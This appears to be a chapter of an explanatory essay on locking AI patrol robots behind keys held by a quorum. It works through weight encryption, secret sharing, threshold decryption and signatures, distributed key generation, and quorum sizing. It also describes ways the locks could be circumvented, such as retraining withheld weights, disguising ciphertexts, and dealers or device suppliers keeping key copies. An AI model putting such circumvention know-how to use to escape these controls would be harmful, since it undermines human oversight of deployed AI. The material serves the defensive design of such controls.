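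Withholding information works only if the machine cannot do without it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) compares several ways of protecting a model. A watermark, a hidden mark that lets the owner prove where a model came from, leaves a stolen copy fully usable. Withholding an adapter, a small add-on that tunes a finished model for a particular task, also leaves the copy largely usable. If the ministry locked up only the adapter that taught a general model to patrol, a thief would still have a working general model. The paper proposes withholding a small set of the original weights, the ones that affect the output most, and reports that the model is useless without them.

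Locking only part of the model needs less protected storage than locking all of it. But a model with slightly wrong weights may work almost as well as before, unlike a key, which decrypts nothing if one bit is wrong. An attacker who has most of the model might therefore retrain the missing part until it is good enough, which he couldn't do if the whole file were encrypted.

Two other proposals build the lock into the model's computation. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) describes training a model to be accurate only when its input includes a signal tied to a particular piece of hardware. *LLA* (2025) adds small locking units to an AI chip, which shuffle some of the model's intermediate results so that they come out right only with the correct key. A thief can't remove either lock by deleting a yes-or-no test, but he still holds everything the model learned, in altered form, and the lock lasts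 only until someone finds out how to undo the alteration. Cryptographers have spent decades attacking standard encryption, while these newer schemes have had far less scrutiny.

### Copies, spares and substitutes

Encrypted weights have one advantage over a locked warhead, since they really do lack something essential. In other respects they are harder to protect.

A thief who tampers with a warhead may destroy it. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a planning assumption that a renegade government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. Someone who steals an encrypted file sacrifices nothing when an attack fails, because he can make as many copies as he likes. He can attack the copies for years in a place where no troops will look for them, or wait for somebody to leak the key.

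The robots are harder to copy, but the ministry owns 10,000 of them. If its engineers ruin 50 while learning to get past the tamper protection, the ministry loses half a percent of its fleet and may have a method that works on the rest.

One way to stop copying is to do away with the file. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes protections ranging from encrypted weights, which only approved hardware can decrypt, to weights burned permanently into a chip's transistors. The burned-in model comes closest to an integral lock because it is physically part of the machine. Burning it in keeps the model in the chip but doesn't control who uses the chip, so the ministry could run it freely unless the designers also built in a gate. The ministry would also have to replace the chip to get a better model.

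Destruction is also a weaker threat for data. The digital counterpart of a weak link is a module that erases its keys when someone opens it. Ross Anderson, a security researcher, describes simple versions in which lifting the lid wipes the memory, and more elaborate ones with a processor sealed inside a tamper-sensing core. Making sure that a key is gone can take great care. One control device aboard American airborne command posts was built to blow itself up, but tests showed that chip fragments a millimeter across survived. Programmers then rewrote the software to store each key in two pieces more than a millimeter apart.

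Making a device erase its key when someone tampers with it would be wasted effort if the same key were also on a server. If a patrol robot erases its data key when an engineer opens the case, the ministry loses only that robot's copy. It can carry on if it has the key elsewhere or a readable copy of the weights. The erasure hurts only an owner who must go back to the key holders for a replacement.

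That makes false alarms easy for an honest owner to recover from. A disabled warhead has to go back to the factory, but a robot that has wiped its key needs only a new release from the holders, so its designers can make the alarm sensitive. They still have to give mechanics access. Anderson recalls that in the 1980s an engineer who came to change a module's battery could switch off the tamper sensor on one visit and take the keys on the next. Nuclear weapons have a separate unlock code for servicing, which needs guarding like the code that arms them.

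An owner who cannot decrypt one AI model can try another, so encryption restrains him only as long as no available substitute is good enough for what he wants to do. Nuclear designers had least reason to worry about this limit, because a thief who ruins a warhead cannot easily get another. The material in its core is scarce and very hard to make.

For general-purpose AI, the wait for a substitute is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index meant to track models over time. On December 3, 2026, the best model with downloadable weights matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. If that gap persists, locking up the most capable closed model keeps its abilities exclusive for about three months. The index does not measure how well a model steers a robot, so the gap for patrol work could be longer or shorter.

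The gap matters less than the difficulty of the task. The ministry might have to wait three months for an open model if patrolling a square required the very best one, but if last year's models could already do it, the ministry could respond to the key holders' refusal by installing a different file right away.

The holders have more power over parts that nobody else publishes. A downloaded model may recognize people in a camera image, but it does not come with the code that drives this robot's motors and trigger mechanism. If that code is also encrypted, or if the chips accept only firmware that the holders have signed, the ministry also has to write its own control software and get the hardware to run it, or replace the hardware. A government with good engineers could do that eventually, but it would take more people and time than having one technician load a new model from a memory card.

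## How can several people hold one key that none of them has?

Encrypting the patrol robots' weights and control software makes the key necessary to run them, but the minister could still keep that key himself. To prevent this, the designers have to divide it among five people so that any three of them, but no fewer, can use it.

Padlocks can do this on a small scale. For every pair among five holders, the designers fit a lock that neither of the two can open, and give copies of its key to the other three. Five people form ten pairs, so the door needs ten locks and each person carries six keys. But the number of locks and keys grows quickly with the size of the group. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) cites a textbook puzzle in which any six of eleven scientists must be able to open a cabinet. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. Shamir's own method needs only one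 number per person.

### Points on a curve

Two points fix a straight line, and three fix a parabola (if no two lie directly above each other). In general, exactly one polynomial of degree *k* − 1 or less passes through *k* such points. If two different ones did, their difference would be a nonzero polynomial of degree *k* − 1 or less that is zero in *k* places, but such a polynomial can be zero in at most *k* − 1.

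In Shamir's scheme, a dealer makes the secret the height of a curve at *x* = 0. To require three holders to recover it, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree 2, with the secret as its constant term and random numbers as the other two coefficients. Each holder gets the height of the curve at a different point.

Suppose the secret is 5 and the random numbers are 3 and 2, so that f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x². The dealer calculates modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. At x = 1 the height is 10. At x = 2 it is 19, which leaves 2, and at x = 3 it is 32, which leaves 15. The fourth and fifth holders get 15 and 2. The repeated numbers do no harm because they belong to different values of x.

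Any three holders can recover the secret by multiplying each of their shares by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on which holders take part. Holder *i*'s weight is the product of *j*/(*j* − *i*) over the other participants *j*. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, so the sum is 3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 15 = 39, which is 5 modulo 17. For holders 1, 3 and 5 the weights are 4, 3 and 11 modulo 17, and the sum is 107, which is also 5 modulo 17.

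Now suppose only holders 1 and 2 conspire. From their shares they can work out that the secret is 24 plus the third holder's share, modulo 17. But that share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too. For example, the curve 6 + 10x + 11x² also passes through both of their points, and its secret is 6. For each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one curve passes through both points, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any of these curves. The two conspirators therefore know no more about the secret than someone with no shares, however much computing power they have.

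The remainders are essential to keeping the secret hidden. If the dealer used ordinary whole numbers instead, the first two holders would have 10 and 19. If they also knew that the coefficients were non-negative whole numbers, they could narrow the secret to 1, 3, 5 or 7. A real system uses a prime number of about 256 bits in place of 17.

### The machine that puts the key together

Shamir illustrated his scheme with a company that signs its checks digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share, and a signing device accepts any three cards. The device rebuilds the signature key, signs the check and destroys the key. Shamir pointed out that nobody has to protect the device from inspection, since it contains no secrets between uses.

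Plain secret sharing protects a key in storage but not while it is in use, so somebody has to protect the signing device from alteration. A technician who changes the device to save the key need only wait for one legitimate check before he can sign as many as he likes. The executives would still have their cards and would notice nothing. A ministry server that collected the patrol robots' key shares would have the same weakness.

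Desmedt and Frankel (1990), in *Threshold cryptosystems*, objected that whoever receives all the shares "may keep the key." They thought this especially serious for public-key encryption, because a public key is harder to change than an ordinary secret key. They proposed threshold decryption, in which the holders decrypt a message without bringing their shares together.

### Decrypting with the key in pieces

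Desmedt and Frankel built their method on ElGamal, a public-key system from 1985 that works with powers of a number. A small version can reuse the five shares above. Modulo 103, the powers of 8 repeat after 17 different values, because 8^17 leaves a remainder of 1. Arithmetic on the exponents therefore works modulo 17, just as it does for the shares.

1. The private key is 5, and the public key is 8^5, which is 14 modulo 103. In this toy version anyone could find the 5 by trying all 17 exponents. Real systems have around 2^252 possible exponents, and nobody knows a practical way to find the right one with an ordinary computer.

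2. To encrypt the message 79, the sender picks a random exponent, say 3. He computes 8^3 = 100 and a mask, 14^3 = 66. Then he multiplies the message by the mask, which gives 64, and publishes the pair (100, 64).

3. Someone with the whole private key could compute the mask as 100^5, because (8^3)^5 equals (8^5)^3. Dividing 64 by the mask would then recover 79.

4. Nobody has the whole key, so three holders each raise 100 to the power of their own share. Their partial results are 100^10 = 30, 100^2 = 9 and 100^15 = 23.

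5. Anyone can combine these by using the weights 3, −3 and 1 as exponents: 30^3 × 9^−3 × 23 = 66. This is the mask, and dividing 64 by it gives 79.

The last step works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The combined exponent is 3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 15, the same sum that recovered the secret before, but this time nobody can read the result because it stays in the exponent. The holders reveal the partial results 30, 9 and 23 but keep 10, 2 and 15 secret. The next message will use a different random exponent, so the old partial results will not help decrypt it.

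A dishonest or careless holder could still spoil the result by sending a wrong number, and the others would not know whose number was wrong. So each holder attaches a proof that her number is correct. During setup, everyone learns the value of 8 raised to each holder's share. The first holder must then show that she used the same exponent to turn 8 into her public value and 100 into her partial result.

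To do so she picks a random number *s* and publishes 8^*s* and 100^*s*. A hash function, which scrambles its input into an unpredictable number, turns these and the other public values into a challenge *e*. She answers with *f* = *s* + *e* × her share. Anyone can check that 8^*f* = 8^*s* × (her public value)^*e* and that 100^*f* = 100^*s* × (her partial result)^*e*. The random *s* hides her share. If she had used different exponents for her public value and her partial result, her answer could pass both checks for only one value of *e*, and at real key sizes she would have practically no chance of getting it.

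### Disguised requests

Another weakness of basic ElGamal is that a requester can disguise a ciphertext, which matters if the holders judge requests by what they unlock. Suppose 79 is the robots' data key and the holders have refused to decrypt (100, 64). A ministry clerk multiplies the first number by 8^5 and the second by 14^5, which gives (61, 93). The new pair looks unrelated to the old one but also decrypts to 79. The clerk can submit it as the encrypted key for some traffic-survey drones. If three holders approve, they release the data key they meant to withhold.

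Shoup and Gennaro (2001) published two practical schemes that withstand such chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the attacker gets other messages decrypted to learn about the one he wants. They proved the schemes secure under the common idealization that the hash function is perfectly random. Das, Ren and Yang, in *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH*, describe a slightly modified version of one scheme, in which the sender adds a proof that only someone who knows the random exponent could have made. Each holder checks this proof before computing anything. The clerk does not know the exponent behind the original pair, so he cannot make a valid proof for the disguised one.

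The check shows that nobody has reworked an old ciphertext, but not what the ciphertext contains, so the holders also need a reliable record of which locked key belongs to which model.

### A small key for a large file

The ministry's engineers lock the weights with the data key, then lock the data key under the holders' joint public key. The holders never have to process the 4-gigabyte file, because a request to them contains only the locked data key, which is about 160 bytes in a scheme like Shoup and Gennaro's.

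*Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) uses this two-layer design in a working service for threshold cryptography. Its inner layer is a standard symmetric cipher that also detects changes to the file, so a robot with a wrong or damaged key would report an error instead of loading garbled data.

The engineers could instead split the weights directly with Shamir's method, but each share would be as large as the file. Three holders would have to send a total of 12 gigabytes for every approval, and all five would need new shares whenever the model changed. With two layers, the engineers can encrypt a new version with a new data key and lock that key under the same public key without the holders' help. The holders keep their old shares.

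The design's main limitation is that the combined result is the data key itself. Whoever receives it can save its 32 bytes and decrypt the same file again without asking anyone. Three approvals for a one-day exercise would therefore unlock the robots' weights permanently, unless something else keeps the data key from being copied. The private key stays divided, so the holders can still refuse requests to decrypt other files.

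Anyone who intercepts three partial results and has the locked data key can do the same multiplication as the robot, so the holders should encrypt their results to a key that only the intended device has. Some threshold schemes leave even the decrypted message, here the data key, in shares so that none of the holders learns it. But an ordinary chip on a robot still needs the whole data key to decrypt the weights.

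### Signing together

Holders can also sign with a divided key. In a threshold signature scheme, they jointly produce one signature. A robot checks it against a single public key and doesn't need to identify the holders who took part.

One common type, the Schnorr signature, uses almost the same formula as the proof above. The signer computes *f* = *s* + *e* × the private key, where *e* is a hash of the message and other inputs. Since the formula only adds and multiplies, each holder can compute a part of *f* with their own share, and the parts are then combined using the weights. The holders must also create the random number *s* jointly, because anyone who knew both *s* and *f* could work out the private key.

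FROST, a well-known threshold signing scheme, takes two rounds of messages, though the holders can complete the first round before they know what they will sign. Barbaraci and colleagues note that one misbehaving participant can make a signing attempt fail. The others would then have to try again without that person.

The two kinds of approval suit different purposes:

| | Threshold decryption | Threshold signature |
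|---|---|---|
| What the holders produce | The data key | A signature on one particular message |
| What it can gate | Reading encrypted weights or firmware | Installing new firmware, or obeying a particular order |
| Whether the recipient can reuse it | Yes, on the same file, for as long as the file exists | Only with the same message, which can include an expiry date |
| What the machine has to do | Nothing special, since it cannot run without the key | Check the signature and refuse to run if it is wrong |

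A signature can authorize something much more specific than a data key can. The holders could sign a permission for 200 named robots to patrol one district until midnight, and nobody could change the number of robots or the deadline without invalidating it. To enforce the permission, each robot needs hardware that always checks it and a clock that the ministry cannot set back. With decryption, the holders cannot attach an expiry date to the 32-byte key they release. A gate can use both methods, with decryption to unlock the weights and a signature to authorize each deployment.

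### The search for reliable schemes

The mathematics is decades old, but there is still no general standard for threshold schemes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets widely used cryptographic standards, took a step toward one in January 2026. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites researchers to submit designs along with open-source code, security analyses and performance measurements. NIST wants to collect material that experts can examine in public. The process is "not a competition for selection of a standard" (Brandão, 2026, *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call*), and NIST expects to report on the submissions around 2027.

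The call has two classes. Class N covers threshold versions of methods that NIST already specifies, including signatures, decryption and key generation. Signatures from these schemes must pass the standard check, so a chip that already verifies such signatures could accept a jointly made one without modification. Class S covers other methods, such as those that are easier to divide among several parties. ElGamal decryption would belong in Class S, because the decryption methods in Class N come from RSA, an older public-key system, and from newer systems meant to resist quantum computers.

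NIST asks for a strength of about 128 bits, meaning the best known attack should take roughly 2^128 steps. Submitters must also prove that the key stays secret when some participants actively cheat. They must state how many participants an operation needs and how many an attacker can corrupt before each protection fails, because these numbers can differ. In a four-of-five gate, for example, the key would stay secret even if three holders were corrupt, but any two could block every request.

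A scheme may satisfy the call even if a cheating participant can stop an operation, as long as the key remains secret. A company that can investigate and try again may find this acceptable. In a quorum gate, however, it could give each holder an unintended veto, so a gate needs a scheme that identifies the cheater and lets the others continue.

Das and colleagues note that many natural and practical threshold decryption schemes have been proven secure only against attackers who decide in advance which holders to corrupt. A minister would more likely wait to see who refuses, then bribe or threaten those people. The lack of a proof against such adaptive attackers does not mean that anyone knows how to break the schemes this way. NIST strongly prefers these proofs but accepts a careful technical argument instead, because the proofs are hard. Das and colleagues prove two variants of ElGamal secure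 against adaptive attackers, with efficiency comparable to that of the older schemes.

Teams had to preview their plans before submitting anything. NIST (2026) lists 26 proposals from the first round of previews, 10 from the second and 24 from the third, which ended on October 13, 2026. By the categories the teams chose, 40 of the 60 proposals involve signatures and only 7 involve public-key encryption or decryption. The two proposals for decryption in Class N both came in the third round. Designers who want to lock weights will therefore have fewer well-studied schemes to choose from than those signing firmware.

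The call set October 19 as the deadline for complete submissions, but NIST later said it would confirm the dates only after the third round. Any resulting schemes will have to account for quantum computers, which could break ElGamal and most signatures now in use. NIST plans to disallow its own quantum-vulnerable signature and public-key encryption standards by 2035.

### How fast a quorum can work

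Barbaraci and colleagues measured their service on groups of 7, 31 and 127 servers, each limited to one virtual processor. Each operation needed about a third of the servers to take part (3 of 7, 11 of 31 or 43 of 127). The researchers raised the number of requests per second until delays began to grow disproportionately.

Shoup and Gennaro's decryption scheme handled at most 64 requests a second with 7 servers, 8 to 16 with 31, and 2 with 127. Spreading the servers across data centers in Europe, North America and Australia made each answer slower but hardly changed these rates. FROST signatures also reached 64 a second with 7 servers, but fell to one a second with 127, partly because FROST needs an extra round of messages. Varying the message size between 256 bytes and 4 kilobytes made little difference, as expected from the two-layer design.

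These figures come from a test in which the servers approved every request automatically and the shares came from a trusted dealer, who could have kept a copy of the key. They still suggest that computing time would not be a serious obstacle for a small quorum. If all 10,000 patrol robots share one data key, one request unlocks them all. If each robot had its own data key, seven servers at 64 requests a second would unlock the whole fleet in under three minutes, which is probably less time than the holders would need to read the ministry's request.

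## Who creates the key, and could they keep a copy?

In Shamir's scheme, the whole private key exists at some point on the computer of the dealer who makes the shares. Cryptographers call this party a trusted dealer because the holders must trust it. If the interior ministry or its contractor deals the shares for the patrol robots, it can keep a copy of the key and later unlock the weights without asking any of the five holders.

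An audit of the shares would not reveal whether the dealer kept a copy of the key, because the holders have the same five numbers either way. The copy could be a slip of paper, since a 256-bit key can be written as 64 characters. Desmedt and Frankel's threshold decryption keeps the key in pieces during use, but it still relies on a center to create the key. They wrote that the center "can blow itself up" once it has handed out the shares, though nothing in the mathematics guarantees that it will.

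FROST's specification, the RFC Editor's *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (2024), still lets users choose between a dealer and joint key generation. Those who choose a dealer must trust it to generate good random numbers, keep the secrets confidential and delete them afterwards. The random numbers matter because a dealer that produced them with a formula, and remembered the starting number, could recreate the key after deleting it.

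### Shares that do not fit together

A dealer can also hand out wrong shares. In a small gate where any two of three holders can act, the curve is a straight line. If the dealer calculates modulo 11 and uses the line 5 + 8x, the correct shares are 2, 10 and 7. Any two of them recover the secret, 5.

If the dealer gives the third holder 8 instead of 7, the first and second holders still recover 5, but the first and third get 10, and the second and third get 3. The third holder can't tell from her own number that it is wrong. A ministry that dealt the shares could use this trick to make sure only its own appointees' shares worked together.

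The scheme in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987) lets each holder test a share alone. In earlier methods, the dealer had to exchange messages with the holders to prove that the shares were valid. Feldman wanted a method that would work even for a secret shared "among an entire nation."

The dealer raises a fixed number to the power of each coefficient of the line and publishes the results. This example uses powers of 2 modulo 23, so the exponents work modulo 11. The coefficients are 5 and 8, so the dealer publishes 2^5 = 9 and 2^8 = 3. The third holder raises 2 to the power of her share and compares the result with 9 × 3³, which is 13. A share of 7 also gives 13, but a share of 8 gives 3, so she would know that something is wrong.

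The test works because 9 × 3³ equals 2^(5 + 8×3), which is 2 raised to the height of the line at x = 3. At real key sizes, the published numbers do not reveal the line, just as a public key does not reveal the private key. The first published number, 9, is the public key.

All the holders must see the same published numbers. Otherwise the dealer could send each holder a different list that makes a bad share pass Feldman's test. Under the RFC Editor's specification, participants therefore abort if their lists differ. Even when the lists match, the test shows only that the shares fit together, so the dealer may still have the key.

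### Making the key together

*A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party* (Pedersen, 1991) replaces the single dealer with distributed key generation, in which every holder acts as a dealer. Each holder picks a secret number and distributes shares of it to the group. The joint private key is the sum of these secret numbers, but nobody ever adds them up.

Suppose the three holders are a ministry official (number 1), a judge (number 2) and a member of parliament (number 3), and any two of them can act.

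1. Each holder secretly chooses a line. The official picks 3 + 2x, the judge 4 + 5x and the member of parliament 9 + x.

2. Each holder raises 2 to the power of their constant term, which gives 8, 16 and 6. They first publish these values in scrambled form, like sealed envelopes, and open them only when all three envelopes are on the table. The product of the three values is the public key: 8 × 16 × 6 = 768, which is 9 modulo 23.

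3. Each holder also publishes 2 raised to the power of their other coefficient. These values are 4, 9 and 2.

4. Each holder privately sends the others the height of their line at the recipient's number, and keeps the height at their own.

5. The recipients test what they receive. The official sends the judge 7. She computes 2^7 = 13 and compares it with 8 × 4² = 128, which is also 13 modulo 23.

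6. Each holder adds up the three numbers they now have, modulo 11. The sum is their share.

| | Official (x = 1) | Judge (x = 2) | Member of parliament (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the official's line, 3 + 2x | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| From the judge's line, 4 + 5x | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| From the member's line, 9 + x | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of the joint key | 2 | 10 | 7 |

The three lines add up to 5 + 8x, the same line the dealer used, so the joint secret is 5 and the shares are again 2, 10 and 7. This time no computer held the 5. The official knows his own 3, but at real key sizes he could not work out what the other two had added.

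At the end, Pedersen has all the members sign the public key, and an outside body certifies it. Otherwise a ministry clerk could give the engineers a public key of his own, and they would lock the weights for him instead of for the holders.

### Complaints and cheats

If the official sends the judge 8 instead of 7, her test fails, because 2^8 is 3, not 13. She can complain, but the member of parliament cannot tell whether she or the official is lying. Pedersen therefore requires senders to sign the numbers they send. The judge can then publish the 8 with the official's signature, and anyone can repeat the test.

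A signature doesn't help the judge if the official sends her nothing. In a common variant, he must answer her complaint by publishing the disputed number. If it passes the test, the judge uses it and the official stays. If it fails, or he refuses to publish it, the others disqualify him and leave his line out of the sum. An honest sender loses nothing by answering a false complaint, since the person who made it already had the number.

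Pedersen assumes that most participants are honest, specifically that *n*, the number of holders, is at least 2*k* − 1, where *k* is the number needed to use the key. The scheme tolerates up to *k* − 1 cheaters, which leaves at least *k* honest holders to use the key. A three-of-five gate just meets this condition, but a gate that requires four approvals would need at least seven holders.

There must also be enough honest holders for their tests to be meaningful. Suppose the official skips the sealed envelope and waits until the others have published 16 and 6, whose product is 4 modulo 23. He wants the private key to be 1, which makes the public key 2, so he publishes 12, because 4 × 12 is 48, or 2 modulo 23.

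At real key sizes he would not know which exponent produces his 12, so he could not send numbers that pass the test to both of the other holders. If he had two such numbers, he could combine them, as any two holders can, and find the exponent.

That protection depends on at least *k* honest recipients. If three holders in a four-of-five gate conspire, only two honest recipients test what the conspirators send, and two points do not determine a curve of degree 3. A conspirator who published last could then pass every test and know the entire private key. The sealed envelopes prevent this by making everyone choose a value before seeing anyone else's. Designers can also require each participant to prove they know the exponent behind their value.

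*Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* gives a version of Feldman's method that does not need most participants to be honest. It explains that most research assumes an honest majority because the protocol can then finish even if some participants cheat. For a quorum gate, an interrupted setup is annoying but not dangerous, because no robots depend on the key yet and the holders can start again.

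### The advantage of deciding last

*Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2007) showed that a few cheats can still influence which key comes out of Pedersen's protocol by exploiting the rule on complaints. Suppose the official sends the judge a wrong number and waits for her to complain. By then everyone has opened their envelopes, so he can calculate which key each of his possible responses would produce. If he answers with the right number, the public key will be 9. If he refuses, the others will disqualify him, and the key will be 16 × 6, which is 4 modulo 23.

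If he wants an even public key, he refuses. At real key sizes, about half of all public keys are even, so an honest protocol would produce an even key half the time. Because he can choose between two outcomes, he gets an even key about three times in four.

He does not learn the private key this way, but security proofs usually assume that every possible key was equally likely to be chosen. Gennaro and colleagues proved that Pedersen's protocol is still good enough for certain systems that are secure as long as nobody can recover an exponent from a power, including threshold Schnorr signatures. ElGamal decryption relies on a stronger assumption, so designers who want to lock weights have more reason to use the replacement that Gennaro and colleagues proposed.

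In the replacement, the holders settle who is taking part before anyone can learn anything about the key. They first share their numbers using a method from a separate Pedersen paper, *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*. The method mixes a second random number into each published value, so that every possible secret fits what the others can see. The holders test their numbers, complain about any that fail and disqualify cheats before publishing the 8, 16 and 6.

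If the official now refuses to publish his 8, the judge and the member of parliament use the 7 and 9 he sent them to calculate his secret number, 3 × 7 − 2 × 9 = 3, and include it without his help. He can no longer withdraw his contribution after seeing the result.

This requires some extra communication, which hardly matters to five people who create a key once. Later protocols have reduced it. *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* describes one that always finishes within three rounds of messages if most participants are honest. It is also secure against adaptive attackers, who choose whom to corrupt while the protocol is running.

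### Whoever encrypts the weights knows the data key

Distributed key generation protects the holders' private key but not the data key. Whoever encrypts the weights has to know the data key, and so does whoever locks that key under the holders' public key.

The ministry engineer who generates the data key should delete it after encrypting the weights. If he keeps a copy, he can decrypt the weights on all 10,000 robots without sending the holders a request, just as a trusted dealer who kept a copy could.

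He also gets this chance more often than a dealer would. The holders create their private key once, but the engineers need a new data key for each version of the model. The engineers lock each data key without the holders' help, so the holders can't control who sees it.

A gate that relies only on signatures has no data key, so it avoids this problem. If the holders create their signing key together, no engineer needs to know a secret that could forge their approval.

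The five holders could help make the data key, which would stop the engineer from rigging it with a bad random number generator. Each holder would supply 32 random bytes, and a machine would mix them into one key that nobody could predict without knowing all five contributions. But the machine that encrypts the weights still needs the finished key, and whoever controls that machine can save a copy.

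The holders could avoid even this by encrypting the weights jointly, keeping the data key in shares throughout. Brandão and Peralta invite designs for all the necessary parts, which are joint generation of secret random bits, joint use of the standard symmetric cipher AES, and public-key encryption of a message that exists only in shares. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the holders' computers would have to cooperate on 250 million blocks to encrypt a 4-gigabyte file. That is far more work than unlocking one data key, and the developer would still have its readable copy of the weights.

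### Who supplies the holders' computers

The holders cannot do this arithmetic by hand with 256-bit numbers, so each depends on a device and a program. If the ministry supplies all five devices, it can program them to send it their shares, or to pick "random" numbers from a list it knows. Feldman's tests would still succeed, because they check whether the numbers fit together, not whether they are secret. In the small example, a ministry that knew the 3, 4 and 9 could add them up to get the key.

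Key holders who are nominally separate can easily end up with access to each other's shares. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) presents software that lets research sites analyze their data together under a divided key. Narasimhan runs all the parties inside one program to make the examples easy to reproduce, which puts each party's share within reach of the others. Real separation requires each party to control its own process, and it also depends on how the parties secure their connections, code and key storage.

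Designers can reduce their dependence on any one supplier, for example by having inspectors examine the design and code of sealed hardware, then generating the shares inside it so that they are never released. A similar device could encrypt the weights and then erase the data key. The holders would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the inspectors and everyone who handled the device after the inspection. Cutting a chip open for close study destroys it, so the holders have to assume that their own chips match the one the inspector examined.

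The holders could also use programs from different developers on different makes of computer. An attacker would then have to corrupt three suppliers instead of one to steal enough shares from a three-of-five gate. The benefit is smaller if the suppliers rely on the same components, and developers often use the same cryptographic libraries.

A holder can also check two independent programs against each other by rolling an ordinary die about 100 times, which provides 256 bits of randomness, and entering the same rolls into both. The programs turn the rolls into secret numbers by the same public rule, and the holder compares the values each produces for publication. This would expose a program that used numbers its maker knew instead of the dice rolls. But it also puts the holder's secrets on a second computer, and the comparison can't show whether either computer is leaking them.

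A witnessed ceremony makes some kinds of cheating harder. The holders meet in one room and follow a written script in front of cameras and observers from rival institutions, much as the managers of the internet's root key do. Witnesses can confirm that everyone saw the same published values, that nobody left with a memory card and that someone destroyed the drive of the machine that encrypted the weights. They cannot see what a chip is computing, so they still have to trust the devices in the room. If the ceremony is to protect the data key as well as the private key, the ministry has to hold a new ceremony every time it updates the model.

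## How many key holders should have to agree?

Before the holders create a joint key, they have to choose *k*, the number of them who must act together to use it. Raising *k* means that a minister who wants to misuse the patrol robots has to win over more people, but it also makes an honest government less likely to find enough holders in an emergency.

Nuclear planners face the same conflict. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, insiders speak of an "always/never rule," under which a weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it is not. The political scientist Peter Feaver made this famous as the always/never dilemma. It is a dilemma because steps toward one goal tend to make the other harder to achieve. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes nuclear states moving back and forth between tight central control and delegation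 to commanders.

The US military sets numerical standards for "always" as well as for "never." *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes how it grades the radio link that lets an aircraft launch Minuteman missiles. A link that works 99 percent of the time is fully satisfactory, and one below 96 percent is unacceptable. The military also estimates how often crews would receive a valid order and act on it in time, but it leaves this estimate out when it calculates whether a weapon would reach its target. Hayes objects that the overall chance of carrying out an order is therefore unknown. The ministry would make the same mistake if it tracked how often its robots broke down but not how often it failed to reach three key holders.

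### The arithmetic of a quorum

If *n* − *k* + 1 holders refuse or cannot answer, only *k* − 1 are left, and the gate stays shut. In a three-of-five gate, that takes three holders, so no single holder has a veto. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) gives the matching limits for keys that guard cryptocurrency. The owner can lose up to *n* − *k* keys and still spend the money, while a thief who steals up to *k* − 1 keys cannot spend it.

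Suppose each of the ministry's five holders has a 5 percent chance of being unreachable when a proper request arrives, and a 5 percent chance of being compromised, for example by a bribe or a hacked computer, when someone makes an improper request. If these chances are independent, the probability that exactly three holders are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113 percent, where 10 is the number of ways to pick three people out of five. Adding the chances for four and five gives a 0.116 percent chance that at least three are compromised.

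| Approvals needed | Refusals that block | Proper order fails | Improper order succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2.26% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.116% | 0.116% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2.26% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |

By the military's standard for the airborne launch link, requiring three of five key holders to agree would be fully satisfactory, requiring four would be less than fully satisfactory, and requiring all five would be unacceptable. The comparison is rough because the military applies that standard to one radio link, not to the whole chain of command.

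### An election that nobody could count

If every key holder must approve, any one of them can block a decision, even unintentionally. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a worldwide society of encryption researchers, adopted such a rule for its 2025 leadership election. Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the votes, and all three had to take part. heise online's *WTF* explains that the association feared collusion between two trustees much more than locking itself out.

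Voting ran from October 17 to November 16 (Turner, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). Then one trustee, the cryptographer Moti Yung, turned out to have permanently lost his part of the key. IACR (2025) called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake," voided the vote and started a new one on November 21. It also adopted a two-of-three rule for future votes and promised the trustees written instructions.

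In the comments on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, a reader asked whether any two trustees could now collude, and they could. With the same 5 percent chances as before, going from three of three to two of three cuts the risk of a lockout from 14 percent to 0.7 percent but raises the risk of successful collusion from about 0.01 percent to 0.7 percent. Another reader suggested three of five, which would require two more trustees but would still stop any two trustees from colluding and would lower the risk of a lockout to 0.116 percent.

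The association lost only a month because its members could vote again. If the ministry's holders lost three of their five shares, nobody could use the joint key again, and the weights would be lost unless someone had kept a readable copy. As long as at least three shares survive, the holders can replace the missing ones.

### Weighing misuse against paralysis

A three-of-five rule gives misuse and the failure of a proper order equal weight, which is right only if they are about equally harmful. Requiring a fourth approval lowers the chance of misuse by 0.113 percentage points but raises the chance that a proper order fails by 2.14 points, which is 19 times as much. The fourth approval is worth requiring only if misuse is more than 19 times as harmful as failure, after weighting each by how often that kind of order comes up. A fifth would be worth requiring only if misuse were about 6,900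 times as harmful. Two approvals would be better than three if failure were more than 19 times as harmful as misuse.

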